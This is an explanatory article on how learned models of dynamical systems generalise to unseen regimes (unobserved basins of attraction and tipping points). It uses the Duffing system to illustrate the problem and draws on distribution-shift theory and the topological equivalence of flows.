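# Out-of-domain generalisation under topological shift: predicting dynamical regimes that were never observed

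## Dynamical systems and how models of them are learned from data

A dynamical system is a system whose state changes over time according to a rule. Examples include pendulums, the weather, animal populations and nerve cells. Scientists have traditionally worked out the rule by hand, from theory and experiment, but many now try to learn it from recordings with machine learning. Out-of-domain generalisation under topological shift is the problem of using such a learned model to predict a kind of behaviour that never occurred in the training data and that differs in its basic form from everything that did.

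Many neurons rest at a steady voltage when left alone but can also fire a regular train of voltage spikes. In some, both behaviours are possible under exactly the same conditions, and the starting state determines which occurs. Suppose a researcher records such a neuron only at rest, occasionally nudging it and watching the voltage settle back, and fits a model to those recordings. The model may reproduce every recording almost perfectly, but it is far from obvious that its predictions about spiking can be trusted.

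Marin, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *High Prevalence of Multistability of Rest States and Bursting in a Database*, point to a variety of neurons in which different activity patterns coexist, so that a brief stimulus can lastingly change a cell's activity. In the model of *Dopamine Neurons Change the Type of Excitability in Response to Stimuli*, rest and repetitive spiking coexist over a range of applied currents. *A Codimension-2 Bifurcation Controlling Endogenous Bursting Activity and Pulse-Triggered Responses* notes the same coexistence in the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the squid giant axon.

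### States, attractors and basins

Daniel Durstewitz's group at the Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim has done much of the work on this problem. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the problem with a simplified neuron model that has two variables, the membrane voltage V and a quantity n that controls a fast potassium current. The neuron's state is the pair (V, n), so its state space, the set of all states it can be in, is a plane. At each point, the equations give a direction and a speed of change. This rule is the vector field, the f in dx/dt = f(x), where x is the state. Following the vector field from a starting point traces out a trajectory. Two trajectories can never cross, because the vector field would have to point two ways at once. Anyone who knew the vector field everywhere could work out the system's future from any starting state. A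 recording, or time series, is a sequence of measurements taken along a trajectory, and it gives direct information only about the states the trajectory visited.

Trajectories often settle toward an attractor, a set of states that nearby trajectories converge to. The simplest attractor is a single point, an equilibrium where the vector field is zero, like the neuron's resting state. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the state travels round repeatedly, as in regular spiking. A chaotic attractor is a bounded set on which the motion never exactly repeats. The standard example is the Lorenz system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a minimal model of atmospheric convection.

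The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, distinguishes these cases. It is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate, so two trajectories that start a tiny distance d apart are roughly d·e^(λt) apart after time t. A system with n variables has n exponents, one for each direction of stretching or shrinking. Around a point attractor, every exponent is negative and nearby trajectories converge. On a stable limit cycle, the largest exponent is zero because the distance between two points on the loop neither grows nor shrinks on average. On a chaotic attractor, the largest exponent is positive. A small error doubles about every ln 2/λ units of time, so detailed forecasts soon become worthless however good the model is.

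An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end up on it. In the two-variable neuron, the resting state has one basin and the spiking cycle has another. The curve separating the two basins runs through a saddle, an equilibrium that is stable in one direction and unstable in another. A system that has two or more attractors at the same fixed parameters, as this neuron does, is called multistable.

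### The Duffing system

The neuron's equations are messy. Most of the experiments that matter later use a simpler system with the same feature, the unforced Duffing system, which Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, adopted as a main test case:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = ay − bx − cx³, with a = −1/2, b = −1 and c = 1/10.

The system behaves like a ball rolling with friction over ground that has two valleys with a hump between them. The ball's position is x, its velocity is y, the friction term is ay, and the height of the ground is −x²/2 + x⁴/40.

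At an equilibrium both right-hand sides are zero. The first equation gives y = 0, and the second then reduces to x(b + cx²) = 0, so either x = 0 or x² = −b/c = 10. That makes three equilibria: the origin, on top of the hump, and the valley floors at (±√10, 0), or about ±3.16. To see which are stable, consider a small displacement u from an equilibrium at position x. To a first approximation it obeys

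d²u/dt² = −(1/2)·du/dt + (1 − 3x²/10)·u.

Trying a solution of the form e^(rt) near the origin gives r² + r/2 − 1 = 0, with roots of about 0.78 and −1.28. One root is positive and the other negative, so the origin is a saddle, and almost any small displacement from it grows. Near x = ±√10 the equation becomes r² + r/2 + 2 = 0, with roots of about −0.25 ± 1.39i. The ball swings back and forth about the valley floor, and the size of the swings shrinks by a factor of e every four time units. Both Lyapunov exponents there are −0.25.

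Textbook treatments of similar systems also give two stable equilibria and a saddle. Duke University's *Stable and Unstable Manifolds I* uses dx/dt = y, dy/dt = x − x³ − βy, which has a saddle at the origin and stable equilibria at (±1, 0). Measuring x and y in units of √10 turns the system above into this one with β = 1/2. In University of Rhode Island's *Velocity Vector Field in Phase Plane*, an asymmetric double-well potential with the same friction has two spiral attractors and a saddle.

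Friction also determines the shape of the two basins. The ball's energy, y²/2 plus the height of the ground, changes at the rate −y²/2, so it never rises. The top of the hump has height zero and the valley floors lie at −2.5. A ball with negative energy therefore can't cross the hump and comes to rest in the valley where it started. For example, every ball released from rest at a position between 0 and √20 (about 4.47) ends at +√10. A ball with more energy may cross the hump once or several times before friction traps it, and small differences in its starting state then determine which valley it ends in. Far from the origin, the two basins therefore form long bands that wind around each other. The boundary between them consists of the states from which the ball would roll up the hump and stop exactly at the top. The equations stay the same when x and y both change sign, so each basin is the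 mirror image of the other through the origin.

So far a, b and c have been constants. They are examples of control parameters, quantities in the equations that shape the dynamics and either stay constant or change slowly. As b increases from −1, the valley floors at ±√(−b/c) move toward each other, and at b = 0 they merge with the origin. For positive b only one valley remains, with a stable equilibrium at its bottom. A qualitative change in the dynamics as a control parameter passes a critical value is called a bifurcation, and this one is a pitchfork bifurcation.

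A dynamical regime is a kind of long-run behaviour, as found in one basin or in one range of a control parameter. In the Duffing system, training data can miss a regime in either way. With b fixed at −1, all the data may come from the right-hand basin when the model has to predict behaviour in the left. Or all the data may come from positive values of b, where there is one stable state, when the model has to predict behaviour at negative values, where there are two. Real systems can change regime abruptly in both ways, since noise may push the state across a basin boundary and a slow drift in conditions may carry the system through a bifurcation. Both events are tipping points. A third kind of tipping point occurs when conditions change too fast for the state to keep up with its moving attractor.

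### What a reconstruction has to get right

Researchers usually judge a forecast by its mean squared error over the next several time steps. Göring and colleagues give three reasons why this is an inadequate test of a learned dynamical system. On chaotic data, even a perfect model's forecast soon diverges from the recording, because tiny errors in the starting state grow exponentially. The mean squared error also doesn't measure long-run properties such as the shape of the attractor, and it is not guaranteed to reveal that the model is missing an attractor.

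Dynamical systems reconstruction therefore has a harder goal, which is to learn a model from time series that reproduces the system's long-run behaviour as well as its next steps. Ideally, a continuous, invertible transformation should map the model's trajectories onto the true ones and preserve their direction (topological equivalence). Durstewitz and colleagues also require the timing to match. They call a reconstruction full if this holds on the whole state space and partial if it holds on one basin of attraction, and they acknowledge that specially trained models often capture only one basin.

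Researchers cannot check equivalence directly on real data, so they use proxy measures. They let the trained model run freely for perhaps 10,000 steps, discard the beginning, and compare the rest with a long trajectory of the true system. A Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two trajectories differ in where they spend their time in state space. The Hellinger distance between their smoothed power spectra measures how much they differ in the frequencies they contain, with 0 meaning perfect agreement. Recent work such as *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports long-run scores of this kind separately from short-term forecast error.

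When Durstewitz and colleagues ran standard forecasting models for 10,000 steps on real recordings, the forecasts typically diverged or flattened to a constant, though some of the models had predicted the first steps well.

Still, the long-run scores can also fail to show that a model is missing part of the system. A model of the Duffing system with only the right-hand valley could score perfectly on short-term error, geometry and frequencies if the test data also came only from the right-hand basin. Averaging the comparison over starting states from the whole plane would reveal the missing valley. That is easy for a simulated system but usually impossible for a brain or a climate, because no one has recordings from every starting state.

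Recordings also often omit some of a system's variables. An electrode, for example, may record only the voltage. Under mild conditions, a list of past values of one measured variable can replace the missing variables. The delay embedding theorem, as Durstewitz and colleagues state it, guarantees that a list with more than 2d entries uniquely identifies each state on an attractor, where d is the attractor's (possibly fractional) dimension. The guarantee covers only the states on that attractor and provides no information about a second attractor that the recording never reached.

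### Four kinds of learner

Four methods recur in the experiments, and they differ mainly in how much they assume about the equations.

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, start from the observation that many physical laws contain only a few terms. Their method, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), takes measured states and their rates of change. The user writes down a library of candidate terms, such as powers and products of the variables or sines and cosines, and a regression finds the coefficients that best reproduce the rates of change. The algorithm then sets every coefficient below a cutoff to zero, refits the rest and repeats until the selection stops changing. For the Duffing system, a library of all polynomial terms up to the third degree has ten candidates for each equation, hence twenty coefficients, of which the true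 equations need four. Brunton and colleagues compare their aim with the step from Kepler's ellipses, which describe the orbits that planets already follow, to Newton's laws, which also hold where no one had collected data and so allowed engineers to land a spacecraft on the moon.

A recurrent network computes the next state from the present one and then repeats the computation on its own output, so the trained network is itself a dynamical system that moves in discrete steps. The Mannheim group favours piecewise-linear versions, which follow a different linear rule in each of many regions of state space. This makes it feasible to calculate their equilibria and cycles instead of searching for them by simulation. Training on chaotic data is difficult because the gradients used to adjust the network explode over long runs. A common remedy, sparse teacher forcing, resets the network at intervals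 to a state inferred from the data.

Neural differential equations model a system in continuous time. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) use a neural network as the vector field, and a standard numerical solver integrates it forward from a starting state. They compute the gradients for training by solving a second differential equation backward in time, which avoids storing the intermediate steps. The method can handle measurements taken at irregular intervals because the solver can compute the state at any time.

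A reservoir computer is a large recurrent network whose internal connections are random and stay fixed. Training fits only a linear read-out that maps the network's activity to the predicted observation, and this regression has a closed-form solution. To forecast, the user warms up the network with a short piece of real data and then feeds each prediction back in as the next input.

For the Duffing system, Göring and colleagues trained 1,116 parameters in the recurrent network, 1,842 in the neural differential equation and 1,000 in the reservoir's read-out. Given enough units and suitable data, these three methods can approximate almost any dynamics, whereas SINDy can only combine the terms in its library. This built-in assumption about the form of the equations is a structural prior, and having a correct one matters a great deal when the data cover only one basin.

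### Benchmarks with a single attractor

For a long time hardly anyone tested these methods on a regime missing from the training data. Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers on reconstruction and sorted the systems used in them by type. Chaotic systems with three variables came up 29 times, linear systems and simple oscillators 24 times, fluid dynamics and other partial differential equations 13 times, experimental data 6 times, and multistable systems only 3 times. (The counts add up to 75, presumably because some papers used several kinds of system.) Even the Duffing system appears in the survey mainly as a benchmark with one chaotic attractor. The group chose the papers itself, so the proportions are rough, but the gap is so wide that a considerably different selection would still show it.

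The choice of benchmarks hid the problem because systems with only one attractor give almost every trajectory the same long-run statistics. A single long recording is enough to characterise those statistics, and test data differ from the training data only by chance. A method can therefore do very well on such tests without anyone learning how it behaves in a second basin. Yet Göring and colleagues consider most complex systems in nature and society likely to be extensively multistable, with examples from neuroscience, optics, chemistry, ecology and climate science. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) still describe prediction beyond the observed regimes as "essentially unresolved".

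## Distribution shift and the conditions for coping with it

Statisticians have long studied a milder version of this problem, in which a model is applied to data from a different distribution than its training data. Even here the standard guarantees of learning theory fail, because they bound the gap between a model's error on a sample and its error on fresh data from the same distribution. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the inequality behind these guarantees, Hoeffding's, no longer holds across two distributions. Any guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption about how the training data relate to the new data.

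### Covariate, label and concept shift

A model receives an input x and has to predict an output y. Their joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x)·p(y|x), where p(x) describes how often each input occurs and p(y|x) describes how the output depends on the input, including any noise. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution p_train(x, y) and the distribution of new data p_new(x, y). All the main types of shift can affect a spam filter, where x is the words of an email and y is its label, spam or genuine.

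Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then used for a new user. The new user receives a different mix of mail, but people largely agree on what is spam.

Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a spam campaign raises the share of spam from 10% to 60%, while spam and genuine mail each look as they did before. If an email's wording is five times as common in spam as in genuine mail, its chance of being spam rises from 36% to 88%, so a filter with the old threshold lets too much spam through.

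Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. Someone may want to receive the very newsletters that everyone else marks as spam.

In learning a dynamical system, x is the current state and y is its rate of change, so the rule that maps x to y is the vector field. Under covariate shift, the system visits different states but the vector field stays the same. Changing the Duffing system's friction coefficient is a concept shift, because the same position and velocity then produce a different acceleration. Adding the coefficient to the model's inputs turns this into a covariate shift, because one fixed rule then covers all values of the coefficient.

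### Importance weighting

Covariate shift has a neat remedy, which Shimodaira introduced in 2000. Let ℓ(h(x), y) be the loss of a model h on one example. Its expected loss in the new domain is

R_new(h) = Σ p_new(x)·p(y|x)·ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ p_train(x)·p(y|x)·w(x)·ℓ(h(x), y), with w(x) = p_new(x)/p_train(x).

The second line is an average over the training distribution, with each example weighted by w(x). A learner can therefore estimate and minimise its error in the new domain using labels from the old domain only. The step from the first line to the second is valid only if p(y|x) is the same in both domains and p_train(x) is above zero wherever p_new(x) is. The second requirement, called the overlap condition, prevents division by zero in w(x).

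Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on patients of whom 90% are under 65, and a clinic where only 20% are under 65 wants to use it. At both sites, the model is wrong for 5% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones, so its error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% at the hospital and 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25% at the clinic. The hospital can estimate the clinic's error rate from its own data by weighting each patient by their age group's share at the clinic divided by its share at the hospital. The weights are 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for a younger patient and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for an older one. The weighted error rate is 0.9 × 0.22 × 5% + 0.1 × 8 × 30% ≈ 25%, which matches the clinic's error rate without using any diagnoses from the clinic.

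Reweighting increases the variance of the estimate. In the table below, the share of older patients in a hospital sample of 1,000 varies while the clinic stays the same. The effective sample size, n/E[w²], is a rule of thumb for how many patients from the clinic itself would give a similarly precise estimate.

| Older patients at the hospital | Weight of each | Expected number in the sample | Effective sample size |
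|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 100 | 155 |
| 1% | 80 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0% | undefined | 0 | none |

At 0.1%, more than a third of such samples contain no older patients, and the weighted estimate is then about 1% when the true error is 25%. A careful analyst would notice that the weights average 0.2 instead of 1, but couldn't correct the estimate. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this kind of incomplete coverage as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

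Weighting also matters less than the derivation might suggest, because it helps mainly when no available model is fully right. Suppose three inputs in a row have the labels 1, 0 and 1, and a learner may cut the row only once. It has to get one end wrong, and it can use the weights to choose the end that is rare in the new domain. A more flexible learner could fit all three points and wouldn't have to choose. When no available model is fully right, p_new/p_train is the best weight in the limit of large samples, a result that *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) traces back to the early literature. When an available model is fully right, weights mostly add noise. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) finds both effects in one model, with bias from ignoring a shift that matters and extra error from correcting one that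 doesn't. It also cites work on kernel methods under limits on the size of the weights, where learning without weights already achieves the best possible rate in some cases.

### A bound on the error in the new domain

Ben-David and colleagues do without weights and bound the new error directly. They consider yes-or-no predictions by models from a class H, and they allow the rule to differ between the two domains. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow, their bound for every h in H is

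ε_new(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½·d + λ.

The first term, ε_train(h), is the model's error rate in the training domain, which labelled training data reveal.

The distance d compares the two distributions of inputs, but only as far as models in H can tell them apart. Any two models in H disagree on some set of inputs, and this set has one probability in the training domain and another in the new one. Twice the largest such difference, over all pairs of models, is d, so it lies between 0 and 2. Estimating it takes no labels. One trains a classifier to distinguish training inputs from new inputs, and the better the classifier does, the larger the distance. (Finding the best possible classifier is computationally hard, so in practice the estimate is approximate.)

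The last term, λ = ε_train(h\*) + ε_new(h\*), is the combined error of the best joint model h\*, the member of H for which this sum is smallest. If λ is large, no model in H has low error on both domains.

The proof of the bound adds up three inequalities. In the new domain, the error of h is at most the error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree. This disagreement rate is at most ½·d higher than in the training domain. In the training domain, h and h\* disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_train(h) + ε_train(h\*).

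No one can estimate λ without labels from the new domain, because it contains ε_new(h\*). Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this and add that anyone with enough new labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt an old model. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a "nonestimable term" as an inevitable part of such bounds. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with the distance between the two labelling rules, but that distance also depends on the unknown rule in the new domain.

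Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in one product category and tested them on clothing. They took λ to be negligible, which is reasonable because words of praise and complaint are much the same for all products. More distant categories gave higher errors, consistent with the bound. For books and DVDs, however, the distance term alone was well above ½, so the bound did not guarantee better accuracy than random guessing.

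Flexible model classes make this worse. If H contains two models that agree throughout the training region and disagree throughout the new region, then ½·d = 1 and the bound holds trivially for any model.

### Assumptions that are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can guarantee success under covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays the same, when only one of d and λ is small. The learner receives labelled examples from the training domain and unlabelled inputs from the new one. Whichever of d and λ is small, for every learner and all sample sizes, there is a labelling rule that gives the learner an error of at least ½ with probability at least ½.

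The second case uses evenly spaced points on a line. The training inputs are the n odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the new inputs are the n even-numbered points. H contains all classifiers that cut the line at one threshold. An interval's share of the odd points differs from its share of the even points by at most 1/n, so d is tiny when n is large. The even points may all have label 0 or all have label 1. Covariate shift holds under either labelling, because no input occurs in both domains and so none can change its label. The learner sees the same data either way, and each prediction that is right under one labelling is wrong under the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more.

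A small d and a small λ together do suffice, by the earlier bound, and covariate shift is then redundant.

A small overlap between the training and test distributions helps little. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples of failure would still hold if every uncovered point were given a very small training probability. A learner with unlimited data would eventually see those points, so the limit applies to samples of realistic size.

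They also describe two tasks with identical training data and identical new inputs. Reweighting lowers the error from 1 to nearly 0 in the first task, but raises it from 0 to nearly 1 in the second, where the labels in the new region have flipped. The second task violates the covariate shift assumption, but the learner has no data that distinguishes it from the first.

### How much data overlap requires

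*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) measures overlap by the weight ratio C, the smallest value of p_train/p_new over all inputs (or over all small regions) that occur in the new domain. Its inverse, 1/C, is the largest importance weight. If the rule is the same in both domains, any model's error in the new domain is at most its training error divided by C. In the clinic example C is 1/8, so a model with a 1% error rate at the hospital has at most an 8% error rate at the clinic. The bound is very useful when the training error can approach zero, but it is nearly useless when noise keeps that error at 20%, because eight times 20% is more than 100%.

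Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that adapting to a new domain can take a lot of data even when C is at least ½, d is zero, and the learner is told that one of two constant answers, "always 0" or "always 1", is perfect in the new domain. A single labelled example from the new domain would show which one. Without it, a learner may need at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))·N) examples in total to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ, where N is the number of possible inputs.

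To see where the square root comes from, suppose half of all inputs have label 1 and half have label 0, the training data cover all inputs evenly, and the new data cover only one of the halves. The learner can find out which half only if the same input appears in both samples. As in the birthday problem, this takes on the order of √N draws. For images of 100 black-or-white pixels, with ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 9 × 10¹⁴ examples. The difficulty lies in estimating the weights. If they were known, the task would be trivial, since they would be 2 on one half and 0 on the other.

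Overlap is far more useful when labels are also somewhat smooth, meaning that nearby inputs usually share a label. The learner can then copy the label of the nearest training example. In Ben-David's guarantee for this method, the part of the error that depends on the sample size m is proportional to m^(−1/(k+1))/C, where k is the number of input dimensions. Halving this part takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and about two million times as much in twenty.

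### Learners that may decline to answer

Much recent work accepts these limits and changes what the learner must do. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that a guarantee against arbitrary shift requires either structural assumptions or a learner that may abstain. It applies abstention to imitation learning in environments whose dynamics have changed. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes two ways of abstaining. In PQ learning, introduced by Goldwasser and colleagues in 2020, the learner declines individual inputs that look unfamiliar and guarantees low error on the rest. In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner either predicts the whole test set with low error or rejects the whole set.

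The second approach has led to efficient algorithms that need no assumptions about the test distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a polynomial-time method for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, under fairly mild conditions on the training distribution. This is probably the strongest kind of positive result now available, but in a region without training data the learner may return no forecast, which is still safer than returning a wrong one.

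Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, comes closer to changing regimes by studying a system that switches between calm and crisis. If crises make up a fraction π of the training data and occur at the next step with probability q, a model's expected error rises by (q − π)·(R_crisis − R_calm). With π = 2%, q = 10% and error rates of 50% in crises and 10% in calm periods, the increase is 3.2 percentage points. If training contains no crises, two environments can produce identical training data and differ only in what happens in a crisis, so every learner has an unavoidable extra error in one of them, however long the calm record is. This limitation fades once crises enter the data. On 25 years of stock indices, the predicted increase in error tracked the actual loss of accuracy fairly well (rank correlation 0.73) when Poudel calculated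 it with hindsight, but estimates from the training data alone showed no significant correlation.

### What makes a shift ordinary

For comparison with new regimes, a distribution shift counts as ordinary if p(y|x) stays the same and the training data cover, at least thinly, every region where the model will be used. More data of the same kind then help, although the amount needed may be impractical. If a model of the Duffing system is trained on the right-hand basin and has to predict the left-hand one, the shift meets the first condition because the same vector field governs both basins. It fails the second because no trajectory in the right-hand basin enters the left-hand one.

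## Topological shift defined and tested on hard cases

Whether two domains overlap depends on where the data lie, while topological shift is a change in the form of the motion. Either the location or the form can change greatly while the other stays the same. Distinguishing the two kinds of change requires an exact criterion for when two systems have the same form.

### Equivalence and conjugacy

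Let Φ_t(x) be the state that a system reaches at time t after starting at x, and let Ψ_t(x) be the same for another system. In the textbook definition that Trede and colleagues use, the systems are topologically equivalent if a continuous, invertible map h with a continuous inverse takes the states of one to the states of the other so that, for every starting state x,

h(Φ_t(x)) = Ψ_τ(h(x)),

where τ may depend on t and x but always increases with t. In other words, h turns every trajectory of Φ into a trajectory of Ψ that runs in the same direction, though perhaps faster or slower. If the timing also matches, so that τ = t everywhere, the systems are topologically conjugate.

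An equivalence pairs equilibria with equilibria, closed loops with closed loops and basins with basins. It can change their positions, sizes and shapes. A limit cycle with a period of one second can be equivalent to one with a period of two seconds, but not conjugate to it, because a conjugacy preserves periods.

The map h must be continuous but need not be smooth, so the criterion treats more systems as equivalent than it might seem to. Consider the Duffing system at positive b, where there is a single valley. At b = 1, the ball swings back and forth as it settles. At b = 0.05, the slope is so gentle compared with the friction that the ball creeps to the bottom without swinging. The two systems are conjugate, although most observers would call the difference qualitative. Near an equilibrium where all motion contracts, topological equivalence depends only on the number of dimensions, not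 on whether the motion spirals or slides in.

### What counts as a topological shift

Trede and colleagues define topological out-of-domain generalisation as correct prediction in regimes that are not topologically equivalent to those seen in training. Their two examples are an unseen basin of attraction and a range of control parameters beyond a tipping point.

The definition fits the second situation directly when the tipping point is a bifurcation. A bifurcation changes the vector field, and the systems before and after it are by definition not equivalent. An unseen basin is less straightforward because there is only one system, which is equivalent to itself. To apply the definition, one has to treat each basin as a separate system and compare the motion in the two. This is valid because no trajectory leaves its basin, but the two basins may still be equivalent.

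The Mannheim group's terminology has changed. In 2024, Göring and colleagues treated the basins of a multistable system as separate domains and called a move between them a distribution shift. Two years later, Durstewitz and colleagues wrote that forecasting across tipping points is much harder than coping with a "mere" distribution shift because the shift is topological, and cited the 2024 paper in support. Göring and colleagues did argue that generalising to new regimes differs profoundly from the problems studied elsewhere in machine learning, but they didn't contrast distribution shift with topological shift. The later claim, that the topological change itself is the source of the difficulty, is stronger. Supporting it would require separating the effect of topology from the effect of having no data in the new region.

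### Three kinds of tipping

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of tipping by cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the current attractor disappears or loses stability. In noise-induced and rate-induced tipping, the attractor persists, but the system's state does not stay near it.

All three types of tipping occur in a climate model with one variable, the ocean's average surface temperature. Ice reflects sunlight, so cooling produces more ice and further cooling. The model has a stable warm equilibrium and a colder unstable one. If the temperature falls below the unstable equilibrium, the planet freezes over. Ashwin and colleagues produced bifurcation-induced tipping by dimming the sun by 0.04% of its initial strength per year until the two equilibria merged. For noise-induced tipping, they kept the parameters fixed and added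 random forcing. For rate-induced tipping, they changed the ice feedback smoothly from one setting to another while preserving both equilibria. The temperature recovered when the rate constant of this change was 0.18 per year, but not when it was 0.19.

A simpler equation shows how the rate alone can do this:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,

where μ is a positive constant and λ grows at a steady rate r. For any fixed λ, there is a stable equilibrium at x = −λ − √μ and an unstable one at x = −λ + √μ. Increasing λ moves both to the left and changes nothing else, so the systems at any two fixed values of λ are topologically conjugate. Between the equilibria, however, the state can move left at a speed of at most μ, which it reaches halfway. If λ grows faster than that, the stable equilibrium runs away from the state, the unstable one overtakes it, and x goes to infinity.

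In terms of the distance y = x + λ, the equation becomes dy/dt = y² − μ + r, which has two equilibria when r is below μ and none when r is above it. Ashwin and colleagues warn against confusing this change with bifurcation-induced tipping, although it looks like an ordinary bifurcation. The rate r is constant over time, and its value determines whether the system can keep up with its equilibrium.

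Durstewitz and colleagues describe tipping points in general as topological changes in the "effective attractor", but acknowledge that noise- and rate-induced tipping can happen without a bifurcation. The two statements are compatible if one compares the attractor the state followed before tipping with the one it follows afterwards. When noise pushes the two-variable neuron from rest into regular spiking, a point gives way to a cycle. But tipping does not always involve a topological change, even in this sense. Noise can push the Duffing ball over the hump from one stable equilibrium to another. Ashwin and colleagues describe a system with a single attractor, which draws in every state as long as λ is fixed. If λ changes too fast, the state breaks away, although there is no second attractor for it to reach.

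Some early-warning methods look for signs that an attractor is losing stability. Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to expect these methods to work for noise- or rate-induced tipping, which can occur without that loss. They also consider noise-induced tipping intrinsically unpredictable. Durstewitz and colleagues are more hopeful about estimating how likely such transitions are, given a model of the whole state space, but they know of no attempt to capture rate-induced tipping with a reconstruction model.

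### Hard cases

In polar coordinates, the trajectories of the system dr/dt = r − r³, dθ/dt = 1 settle on a cycle of radius 1. If the radial equation changes to dr/dt = r − r³/4, the cycle has radius 2. Doubling every distance from the origin turns the original system into the new one with the same timing, so the two are conjugate and there has been no topological shift. But a recording made on the small cycle contains no states from the large one, so the distributions don't overlap and importance weighting is impossible.

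The opposite happens just past a Hopf bifurcation, in which an equilibrium loses its stability and a cycle appears around it. The standard example is

dr/dt = μr − r³, dθ/dt = 1.

When μ is negative, every trajectory ends at the origin. When μ is positive, the origin repels nearby states, and trajectories settle on a cycle of radius √μ. Raising μ from −0.0001 to 0.0001 is therefore a topological change, but the new cycle has a radius of only 0.01. After 100 time units, a trajectory that starts at radius 1 is at radius 0.0702 if μ is −0.0001 and 0.0709 if μ is 0.0001. A little measurement noise would hide the difference, and a model that wrongly predicted a return to the origin would be off by only 0.01 in the long run.

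Göring and colleagues propose two measures of generalisation error, which give very different results for this wrong model. The statistical error is based on how far the points of a model's trajectory would have to move to match the distribution of the true ones. Here, the long-run distance is about 0.006. The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model fails to reach a matching attractor. A match requires, among other things, that the Lyapunov exponents have the same signs. These signs differ between a stable equilibrium and a cycle, so the topological error is 100%.

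Ashwin and colleagues report a classification by Thompson and Sieber that sorts bifurcations by how the new motion relates to the old, which topology leaves out. After a safe bifurcation, a nearby attractor replaces the old one. After an explosive one, the motion ranges more widely but still returns to the neighbourhood of the old attractor. After a dangerous one, the new motion is unrelated to the old. The Hopf bifurcation above and the Duffing system's pitchfork are both safe. At b = −0.001, just past the pitchfork, the two new valley floors are only 0.1 away from the old one. In the climate model, by contrast, the warm equilibrium vanishes and the temperature falls a long way. All of these changes are topological, but the last is far more serious for a forecaster.

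Göring and colleagues used the Duffing basins as a main test of generalisation to a new regime, but by the strict definition, a model trained on one basin and tested on the other does not face a topological shift. The two basins are mirror images, and the reflection h(x, y) = (−x, −y) turns every trajectory in one into a trajectory in the other with the same timing, so it satisfies the definition of conjugacy.

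The same probably applies to the group's chaotic test system, which has two coexisting attractors:

dx/dt = −abx/(a + b) − yz + c

dy/dt = ay + xz

dz/dt = bz + xy.

These equations stay the same when y and z both change sign, so the two attractors are almost certainly mirror images of each other.

A defender of the term could compare the training basin with the whole state space, since a full reconstruction has to cover all of it. The Duffing plane has two attractors and the training basin has one, so they are not equivalent. On this reading, every unseen basin involves a topological shift, which fits the way Trede and colleagues list their examples. But the term then describes a gap in the training data and no longer implies that the motion in the new basin has a new form. The neuron example involves a topological shift on both readings, because no equivalence can map a basin in which every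 trajectory comes to rest onto one with a spiking cycle.

Chaotic systems pose the opposite problem, because very similar attractors can be inequivalent. A trajectory on the Lorenz attractor loops around the left and right wings in an irregular order. Two trajectories leave the saddle at the origin, one to each side, and their sequences of left and right loops are called the kneading invariants. *Bifurcations and strange attractors* credits Guckenheimer and Williams with showing that, if the stretching is strong enough, this pair of sequences completely determines the topology of the maps that describe successive loops. A single different loop far along one sequence can be enough to make two attractors inequivalent.

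Guckenheimer and Williams (1979), in *Structural stability of Lorenz attractors*, studied a geometric model of the Lorenz system. As *Modular knots obey the Chebotarev law* (2021) summarises their result, every flow close to such a model is equivalent, near the attractor, to some member of a two-parameter family, so two numbers are enough to label the infinitely many nearby forms. Williams, in *The Structure of Lorenz Attractors*, quotes an earlier theorem of Guckenheimer's that a certain open set of vector fields contains two groups with topologically distinct attractors, and that members of both groups lie arbitrarily close to every vector field in the set. Tucker later proved that Lorenz's own equations have an attractor of the geometric kind, and *Kneadings, Symbolic Dynamics and Painting Lorenz Chaos. A Tutorial* (2012) describes this attractor as bifurcating constantly as the parameters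 vary.

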